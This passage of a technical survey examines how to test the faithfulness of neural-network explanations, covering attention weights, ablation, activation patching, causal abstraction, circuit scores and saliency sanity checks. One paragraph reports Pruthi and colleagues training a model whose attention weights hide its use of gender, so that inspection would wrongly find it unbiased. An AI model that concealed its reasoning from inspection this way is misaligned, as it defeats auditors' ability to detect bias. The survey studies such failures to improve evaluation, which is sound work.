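Singh and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach, and several of their checks rely on expert knowledge. They worry that researchers can easily invent techniques that solve no real problem, and they see applying a technique directly to a scientific problem as a strong safeguard. If an explanation helps solve such a problem, they write, its relevancy is "indisputable" and domain knowledge can provide the reality check.

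The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tests. Cell biologists know a great deal about how clathrin pits form, so they can judge whether a pattern in the clathrin signal is a believable sign of a successful pit. They can also say whether the finding is useful to them, but they have no special knowledge of the network's weights. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule applies to the comparison between explanation and network, so it gives no reason to ignore what biologists say about cells.

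Using one verdict for both tests confuses them. Singh and colleagues report that importance scores allowed experts to "validate that the model does, in fact use reasonable features", such as the maximum of the clathrin signal and its length. The experts can judge that these features are reasonable, but they know only from the scores that the network uses them. Their approval would be evidence that the scores are right only if the network probably relied on the features a biologist would use, and the skin-lesion classifier shows how unsafe that assumption can be.

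### Models that are supposed to explain themselves

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should avoid the problem by using models they can read. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the model, and then nobody would need the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. She also denies that readable models generally predict worse, at least for data with meaningful features. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person, yet Rudin reports that three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences predict arrests equally well.

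The practical case is strong where such rules exist, but "must be wrong" is too strong. Rudin is discussing explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower claim, such as that the asthma entry lowered a patient's predicted risk, can be entirely true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is "merely a claim that needs to be verified", and give attention as an example. Many language models compute attention weights, which determine how much information they take from each position in the text. Researchers could read these weights without a separate interpretation technique, and many treated a large weight as a sign that a word was important to the prediction.

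In 2019 several groups challenged this. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace looked for very different attention weights that would barely change the model's decision on a given text. If such weights exist, it is hard to see how the original ones explain the decision. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter criticised that test and trained complete rival models that imitated the original's predictions while attending to different words. They also found that some attention weights carry useful information about the model. The two sides disagreed partly because they relied on different assumptions. Jain and Wallace compared similar decisions by one model, while Wiegreffe and Pinter mostly compared models that make the same predictions.

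A later experiment, which Lyu and colleagues describe, depends on neither assumption. Danish Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to give very little attention to words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. Anyone who inspected the attention weights for signs of bias would have concluded that the model was safe to use. The weights were part of the computation, but a small weight on a word did not mean that the word had little influence.

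This reply doesn't weaken Rudin's argument for very simple models, since a person can follow every step of three rules. It matters for designs in which only one part is readable. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows this with a two-part system. A selector reads the whole text and highlights some of the words, and a predictor makes the decision from the highlighted words alone. Researchers commonly accepted the highlights as faithful by design, since the predictor provably saw nothing else.

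But the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in the positions of the highlights, for example by highlighting the beginning of the text for "positive" and the end for "negative". The predictor could then read the answer from those positions and ignore the words. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess the system's decisions from the highlighted positions alone. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69% of the time for one design and 54% for another. This does not prove that the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the design prevented them from doing so. If they did, a reader who concluded that the meaning of the highlighted words led to the decision would be wrong, even though the predictor saw only those words.

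### Degrees of faithfulness

Most of this early work classified explanation techniques as either faithful or unfaithful, and usually as unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect this to continue as long as researchers use only those two categories. Because an explanation simplifies the model, the two will always differ on some inputs, and a determined researcher will find one. A user learns very little from another counterexample about whether the technique is good enough for their purpose.

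They propose degrees of faithfulness instead, and suggest two ways to assign them. A technique might be faithful enough for one model and task, such as rating film reviews, but not for another, such as answering questions. It might also be faithful only for some inputs, so a user could rely on it for a particular case without trusting it everywhere. They leave the exact definitions as a challenge for the field.

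Researchers now have many graded measures of faithfulness, and some evidence suggests that grading helps. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited language models to give answers for known reasons. For example, two edited models both answer that Rihanna is not a singer, one because its edit made her a researcher and the other because its edit made her a lawyer. A good measure should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the model's own edit. Measures with continuous scores did this better than measures with yes-or-no results, but all seven measures tested often failed to beat a random baseline.

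The measures also disagree with each other. Researchers usually compare them by rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the explanations identically and around 0 if their rankings are unrelated. In *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, five measures agreed strongly, a sixth correlated moderately with the others (about 0.5 to 0.65), and two did not correlate with the rest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) extends the idea of fidelity by building a predictor from an explanation and testing how well it reproduces the model's outputs on new data. Its rankings of four techniques had average correlations of only 0.45 and 0.43 with those of two established measures. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues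 trained models to score better on one measure of how faithful their written reasoning is. A related measure improved in only 45 of 72 cases on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on another.

Some of this disagreement may come from poor measurement, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that perfect measurement would not remove it. They construct a small model with four inputs that can be on or off. With all four on, its output is 20. Three explanations assign different importance scores to the inputs, and three established measures grade them:

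- Infidelity treats each score as a prediction of how far the output will drop when that input is switched off, and averages the squared errors.
- Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the two highest-scoring inputs stay on.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two inputs are switched off.

| Scores for inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
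|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the best of the three on one measure. Switching off input 1 while the others stay on lowers the output by 12 points, so the explanation in the top row is exactly right about the effect of removing single inputs. But inputs 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so the same explanation is the worst of the three for identifying which pair is enough to produce a high output.

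Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Every measure compares a claim about the model with the model's behaviour, but a set of input scores does not determine what the claim is. The same scores could mean that the output depends on the highest-scoring inputs, or that those inputs are enough to produce it. A degree of faithfulness therefore means little until someone has chosen the claim, and that choice should depend on how people will use the explanation.

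American lenders must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing those reasons that divides the effect of factors that act together among them. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. The notice correctly identifies the largest contributions under this method. But correcting the figure for credit use alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the factors named. If the lender had recorded that figure wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

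## Faithfulness as agreement under intervention

Under the leading working definition, an explanation is faithful to a model if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model or its input. A faithful explanation of the lender's model would therefore have to predict how far an applicant's risk would fall if one figure changed, which the scores in the lender's notice did not show.

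Besides changing a neural network's input, researchers can overwrite any activation in the middle of a run and let the rest of the network continue from there. This is called an intervention. If a component supposedly supplies the location of the Eiffel Tower, overwriting its activation should change the model's answer when it is asked where the tower is. If the answer stays the same, either the explanation or the test is flawed.

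### Removing a component

Researchers can't simply take a component out of a network, because later layers need a number from it. Ablation therefore means replacing the component's activation with something else, and researchers have to choose what. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compare the choices, mostly on a task known as indirect object identification. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The main options are:

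- Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with its value on one other input, such as the same sentence with the names Gary, Nora and Naomi.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, even though it may look neutral. If a component normally outputs something between 6 and 8, later layers have never received a 0 from it.

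Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies between the inputs. All the sentences in the example call for a name at the end, so these methods preserve the information that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes that too. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if researchers take that behavior as given. The two experiments test different claims, even if the circuit is the same.

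Activation patching uses the same operation as resampling, but often to restore an answer instead of destroying one. In the procedure described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems important for recalling where landmarks are.

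### A component with a backup

An ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that the component was idle. Consider a tiny network with an input x, which is 0 or 1, a main unit a and a backup unit b:

a = x
b = max(0, x − a)
output = a + b

The backup produces something only when the main unit falls short. The table gives the result for x = 1, using zero ablation.

| Ablated | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
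| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Main unit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the ordinary run, the main unit alone produces the output, yet removing it, or patching in its value from a run with x = 0, still leaves the output at 1. This also happens in large language models. Makelov and colleagues cite research by McGrath and colleagues, who found components that are ordinarily dormant but become active when another component is ablated.

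A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and a circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour with everything else ablated. The main unit is sufficient but not necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a common score for sufficiency, which it calls the faithfulness of a circuit C:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

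Here m is a measure of the behaviour, averaged over inputs. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The main unit alone gets a perfect score of (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, but so does the backup alone, although it contributed nothing to the ordinary run.

To test completeness, researchers instead ablate the circuit itself and compute the same fraction, which should be 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters. Ablating the main unit gives 1, so the main unit is not a complete circuit. Only the two units together pass both tests, but this doesn't show which unit was producing the output. To find out, a researcher can ablate the main unit while holding the backup at its ordinary value of 0. The output then drops to 0, so the main unit was producing it.

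### Comparing a network with an algorithm

A circuit identifies the parts that matter, but researchers usually also want to know what those parts compute. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start with an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm to some of the network's activations and translates the values of those activations into values of the variable. If τ is the translation, L the network and H the algorithm, then H is an abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention that sets activations I to values i,

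τ(L with I set to i, run on x) = H with τ(I set to i), run on τ(x)

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, also called activation patching. They run the network on a base input, replace the activations assigned to one of the algorithm's variables with the values they take on a source input, and make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

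Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false. The algorithm copies the inputs into two variables and returns "true" if both are true. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
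| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

All four outputs are right. We align the algorithm's first variable with h₁ and its second with h₂. We then run the base input (0, 1), but replace the values of the first variable and h₁ with those from the source input (1, 1). In the algorithm, the first variable becomes true and the second is already true, so the output should be "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

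With four bases, four sources and two variables, there are 32 possible exchanges. The network agrees with the algorithm on 30, an accuracy of 93.75%. Eight of those 30 agreements were guaranteed because the base and the source were the same.

The trouble lies in the alignment. Each hidden unit mixes the two inputs, and a rotation separates them again:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁
y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

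If researchers exchange y₁ and y₂ instead of the hidden units, all 32 exchanges agree. A poor score can therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong or merely that researchers looked for its variables in the wrong place.

Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation to make the exchanges succeed. They applied it to a network that judges whether the objects within a pair are the same in both of two pairs or in neither, and found a perfect match with an algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair. They also found a perfect match for a language model that judges whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But there the activations that seemed to encode the relation turned out to hold the identities of the two words separately, so even perfect accuracy did not rule out a more detailed and rather different description.

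Checking the network's answers alone would not have revealed any of this. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes another logic network that answers all four inputs correctly but disagrees with the algorithm on six exchanges, giving an accuracy of 81.25%. Further training on the exchanges raised this accuracy to 100% without changing the four answers. But searching over alignments also makes the test easier to pass, and with flexible enough translations any algorithm can be aligned with any network.

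### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, put the working definition into two conditions for attributions. An attribution is faithful, relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, if it satisfies both:

- Agreement: for every intervention in the family, |observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
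- Validity: the model's training included interventions of this kind, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Suppose an attribution predicts that hiding the word "not" will lower the score for "negative" by 2.0, and the score actually falls by 1.8. The attribution passes with a tolerance of 0.5 and fails with a tolerance of 0.1. The prediction must come from the attribution alone, without running the model on the changed input. If a technique computes its scores by hiding one word at a time, it will automatically agree with those experiments, so only a different experiment can test it. For the film review that contains both "awful" and "terrible", adding up such scores would wrongly predict that hiding both words changes nothing.

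The validity condition addresses the objection that a model's response to a mutilated input may reveal nothing about its ordinary behaviour. Madsen and colleagues train their own model by hiding random words and having it fill them in, so inputs with hidden words are ordinary for it. They argue that methods applied to ordinary models cannot guarantee validity, a conclusion that favours their own approach. The condition is still sensible, but it is demanding for research on circuits. Hardly anyone trains a language model with parts of it ablated, so most of the experiments in this section would fail the condition on a strict reading.

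For changes to a model's internal concepts, Madsen and colleagues accept edits that keep each value within its observed range, but this may not be enough to keep the model in a state it would naturally produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, imagine a network whose natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from zero. Each number is within its normal range, but the network never produces the combination. They measured the same kind of departure in real models for three popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search.

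Unnatural activations are harmless to a claim about the output if their difference from natural ones has no effect on later computation. Grant and colleagues also construct a small network where the difference matters. The network has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. Each class has two natural inputs. A common way to turn a B into an A is to take the average activations for class A, subtract those for class B, and add the result to the B input's activations. This works for both B inputs, but for one of them only because it switches on the third unit, which is inactive for all four natural inputs. The patch is therefore not evidence of how the network recognises class A.

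The example also shows a weakness of mean ablation, which is that an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. The average of the two natural A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network does not classify it as A because no hidden unit responds to it.

Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. They warn that the penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

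### The patching illusion

Concern about hidden pathways goes back at least to Makelov and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that patching could make a part of a network appear to hold information that the network reads from somewhere else. Their simplest example has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first also copies the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally uses the difference in the first unit to activate the dormant second one. It adds 2 to each, so h becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if the patch had replaced its input, although the patch did not change the third unit.

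Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. They trained a single direction in a block that earlier research had found to contribute very little, so that patching it would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, with 100% meaning that the preference was gone.

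| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| The trained direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% |
| Only the part that later weights ignore | 0% |

Most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, just as in the three-unit network.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in ways that later weights cancel out, so a good direction will often include some of that variation. They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which carries the input. Removing the part that the output weights cancel out leaves a patch that moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject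 this unit.

That calculation, however, depends on the vector's length. The removal leaves a shorter vector, but Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires one of length 1. Rescaling the vector makes the output 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden units would swap the two directions' roles. The small network shows how the effect can arise, but it can't settle whether the effect should be called an illusion.

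Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patches in that block changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, while Wu and colleagues' own studies often reach much higher accuracies, about 85% in one case. They see the low rate as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a single component is important if patching it removes half of the preference, even if the answer stays the same.

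The first two figures in the table may be the most informative, because a part of the block has a large effect and the whole block has almost none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. If the effects in GPT-2 added up exactly, the rest of the block would have to push back by about 55 percentage points.

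Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the excess to the usual objective for training such directions, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. On film reviews, a direction trained this way in a small model moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire review. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They conclude that a larger effect from a trained direction is not by itself stronger evidence, and suggest always comparing it with the effect of patching the whole activation.

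### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Circuit scores are just as sensitive to the choice of intervention. The published circuit for the task with John and Mary had recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with small, reasonable changes. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the typical score well above 100%, while resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also varied widely between prompts, which was not visible in the average, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

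Miller and colleagues show why the choice of ablation matters, using a small model that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on this model, but all three were perfect when Miller and colleagues compared their results with the circuit that resampling requires.

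Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ask whether a circuit score can at least identify the better of two circuits. Their main score uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the full model gives each possible answer y the probability p(y) and the circuit gives it q(y), then

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

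The circuit's score is the negative average of this quantity over the prompts. A circuit that reproduces the model's probabilities exactly scores 0, and all others score below 0.

They used four tasks in pretrained language models, including the one with John and Mary, and ten in artificial models whose circuits are known in advance. In one experiment, they started from a known circuit, removed some connections and added the same number elsewhere, so that all the circuits for a task were the same size. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts. On another 100, they replaced everything outside the circuit with resampled activations and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For Greater-Than, a task in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year, they instead measured how often the year was later. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one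 with the better score does worse on the second set of prompts.

With resampling, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four pretrained-model tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the artificial ones. Other replacements often did much worse. On Greater-Than, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, slightly worse than chance, and the preferred circuit in those pairs was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate. On one artificial task the rate reached 70.2%. But zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. In comparisons between the published circuit for the task with John and Mary and edited versions of it, zero ablation misranked 3.9% of pairs and mean ablation 33.9%.

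The researchers then compared circuits found by automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate each connection's importance, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. For the four pretrained-model tasks, the table shows how often the score misranked two equal-sized circuits from the same method.

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average loss in misranked pairs, resampling |
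|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

On the artificial tasks, the rates under resampling ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%. On the pretrained models, two other scores, based on the margin between right and wrong answers, had rates similar to those of the KL score.

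How serious this is depends partly on the standard of comparison, which itself relies on resampling. The jump on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that zero ablation and resampling favour different circuits, but that makes zero ablation wrong only if resampling is right. Miller and colleagues would say that each method defines a different task for the circuit. The standard has some independent support, since the known circuits in the artificial models agree with the full model on at least 97% of answers, and agreement generally falls as more of a circuit is replaced. However, Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them.

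Some misranking is also to be expected, because the circuit whose probabilities are closer to the full model's can be the one that chooses a different answer. Suppose the full model gives two answers 55% and 45%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.007 but chooses the other answer. A circuit that gives them 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.41 but chooses the same answer. Under resampling, most of the losses are small. Among the edited circuits for the pretrained models, the median loss was one percentage point, which is 3 answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. But the loss was at least five points in 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs, which is harder to dismiss.

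Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the replaced signals, which change the inputs that the circuit's own components receive. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the discovery experiment and its comparisons with known circuits. In every pair, the misranking held on both sets of prompts and the loss was at least half a point. They then restored some of the signals outside the circuits to their values in the intact model, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

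This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to misranking. But each pair had many chances to succeed, which makes the figure of 96 less impressive. It would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. Restored signals may also carry information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself, which is why Geng and colleagues offer the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a better score.

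### The range of the evidence

An explanation that passes an intervention test has correctly predicted how the model responds to particular changes on particular inputs. For the AND network, researchers can try all 32 exchanges of a single variable, which leaves no untested exchange of this kind that could contradict the algorithm. But the sentences about John and Mary come from 15 templates, and a circuit that does well on them might do badly on a sentence with a different structure.

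The theory of causal abstraction also does not specify which interventions to test, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) goes beyond simple exchanges to include exchanges that use the results of earlier ones. Accordingly, Wu and colleagues claim only that an algorithm with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy is faithful "under the set of interventions we perform".

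Results can change just outside the tested range. Grant and colleagues extend their three-unit network with a context value and a third class, C. Without a patch, the context value would have to reach 1 for the network to answer C. After the patch that turns a B into an A, the network correctly answers A when the value is below 0.75 but answers C when it is higher. An experiment that used only low context values would not reveal this error. Researchers can't check every context for a real language model, so they have to sample, and the explanation is best supported for inputs like those they sampled.

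How natural the interventions need to be depends on the claim. An engineer who wants to control a model by patching it only needs to know that the patch works on the inputs that matter. The patch may work just as well through a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use. But that pathway would be the wrong explanation of how the model ordinarily reaches its answers, however well the patch worked.

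## Controls with nothing to find: untrained networks and random baselines

A negative control is an experiment with nothing to find, so any finding must come from the method. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that a standard analysis of the time reported places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for chance matches.

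The obvious control for an interpretation technique is to apply it to an untrained network, which has learned nothing. If the technique produces explanations that look as good as those it produces for a trained network, then how good they look is not evidence about what the trained network has learned.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this control to heatmaps, also called saliency maps. Their main example was Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They made a heatmap for a picture, replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, then made a new heatmap for the same picture and measured how similar it was to the first. They continued towards the input, one block of layers at a time, until no trained weights remained after 17 stages. In another version,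 they randomised one layer at a time and kept the rest intact.

In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled a 7, and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. If a heatmap of a medical scan looks the same when the network has been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

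| Technique | How it scores pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how fast the output changes with each pixel | Passes |
| GradCAM | By the activations of a late layer, weighted by gradients | Passes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | By a gradient, or an average of gradients, times the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Guided Backprop | By the gradient, with negative values set to zero at many steps of the calculation | Fails |
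| Guided GradCAM | By GradCAM times Guided Backprop | Fails |

Guided Backprop's heatmaps barely changed no matter how much of the network was randomized. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

The mixed results come from multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the zeros are background and the ones belong to a digit. If the trained network's gradients are 1, 2, 4 and −3, the scores are 0, 0, 4 and −3. If the random network's gradients are 3, −2, −4 and 5, the scores are 0, 0, −4 and 5. Both heatmaps highlight the digit, but a digit pixel that counts for the prediction in one counts against it in the other. Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation between such heatmaps stayed high when they ignored the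 signs, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

### What a pass or a failure shows

Failing this control shows that the quality being measured, here the look of the heatmap, doesn't depend on what the network learned. The explanation may still be correct. If a heatmap outlines the junco, the network may in fact rely on that outline, but the heatmap would have looked much the same if the network had relied on something else.

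In the talk *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, Kim, one of Adebayo's co-authors, responds to the defence that techniques that fail might still usefully show features the network could have used. She imagines a classifier of medical images. The heatmaps highlight a dotty texture in images of four organs, so a reader concludes that the network treats dots as a sign of cancer, even though it has classified only two of the four as cancer.

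Passing the test shows only that the explanation depends on the weights, and a false explanation can depend on them too. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the gradient with the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the two inputs get the scores w₁ and w₂. A faulty program that returned these scores in the wrong order would give a false explanation that still depends on the weights.

| Weights | Correct scores for x₁, x₂ | Swapped scores for x₁, x₂ |
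|---|---|---|
| Trained: 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Random: −2, 3 | −2, 3 | 3, −2 |

Randomising the weights changes the swapped scores exactly as much as the correct ones, so the faulty program passes whenever the correct one does. Randomising therefore can't reveal that the faulty program wrongly ranks x₂ as the more important input to the trained model. Changing the inputs does reveal this error, because raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by 5, while raising x₂ by 1 raises it by only 1.

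### Why a good technique might fail

An untrained network still processes its input, so a correct map of its gradients can show the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a one-layer network that slides a single small filter over the image. In an even region, the units all respond the same way and the pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, the responses differ and so do the gradients, even if the filter is random.

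Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can make this worse. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a heatmap of the trained network should mark it, and a heatmap of a random network might reasonably mark it too. If both do, we can't judge the technique from their agreement.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right heatmap would differ from a random network's. In one task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of classes, here the espresso. The network reached about 77% accuracy. With both plain gradients and Guided Backprop, a random network's heatmaps marked both photographs, while the trained network's marked only the espresso.

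The evidence consists of example heatmaps, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop ignores the weights altogether. A heatmap of a single centred object, such as the junco, still can't distinguish a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the revised test gives no reason to prefer either technique, since both pass it, and that the whole approach may be too weak to rank techniques.

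Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures similarity. One common measure, the structural similarity index, compares two heatmaps A and B patch by patch. If we leave out two small constants, it contains the factor

2 × covariance(A, B) / (variance(A) + variance(B))

Two heatmaps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which the test counts as a large change. A technique that returned fresh noise on every run would therefore get an excellent score without using the network at all. Passing the test is evidence that an explanation depends on the weights only when the technique also returns the same explanation each time it is run on the same network. Gradients in deep networks also tend to resemble noise, which improves their score on this test for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

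They also object that randomising from the output down leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank in both cases. This makes the two heatmaps more alike. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in one such network, the outputs before and after were still strongly correlated, so a faithful explanation should not have changed much.

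Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each technique scored highly and recorded how the output changed. Guided Backprop did substantially better than plain gradients on this test, although the randomisation test had ranked it lower.

The argument about early layers is good, but it applies only while some trained layers remain. No trained layers remain at the last stage of the original test, and Guided Backprop's heatmaps still looked the same. The test is still useful for warning about particular heatmaps, but not for ranking techniques. Its results also depend on how researchers run it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that techniques that leave gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomisation, but that some of the behaviour depends on the method of randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still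 uses the original procedure, and reports that two measures of correlation fell at different rates.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

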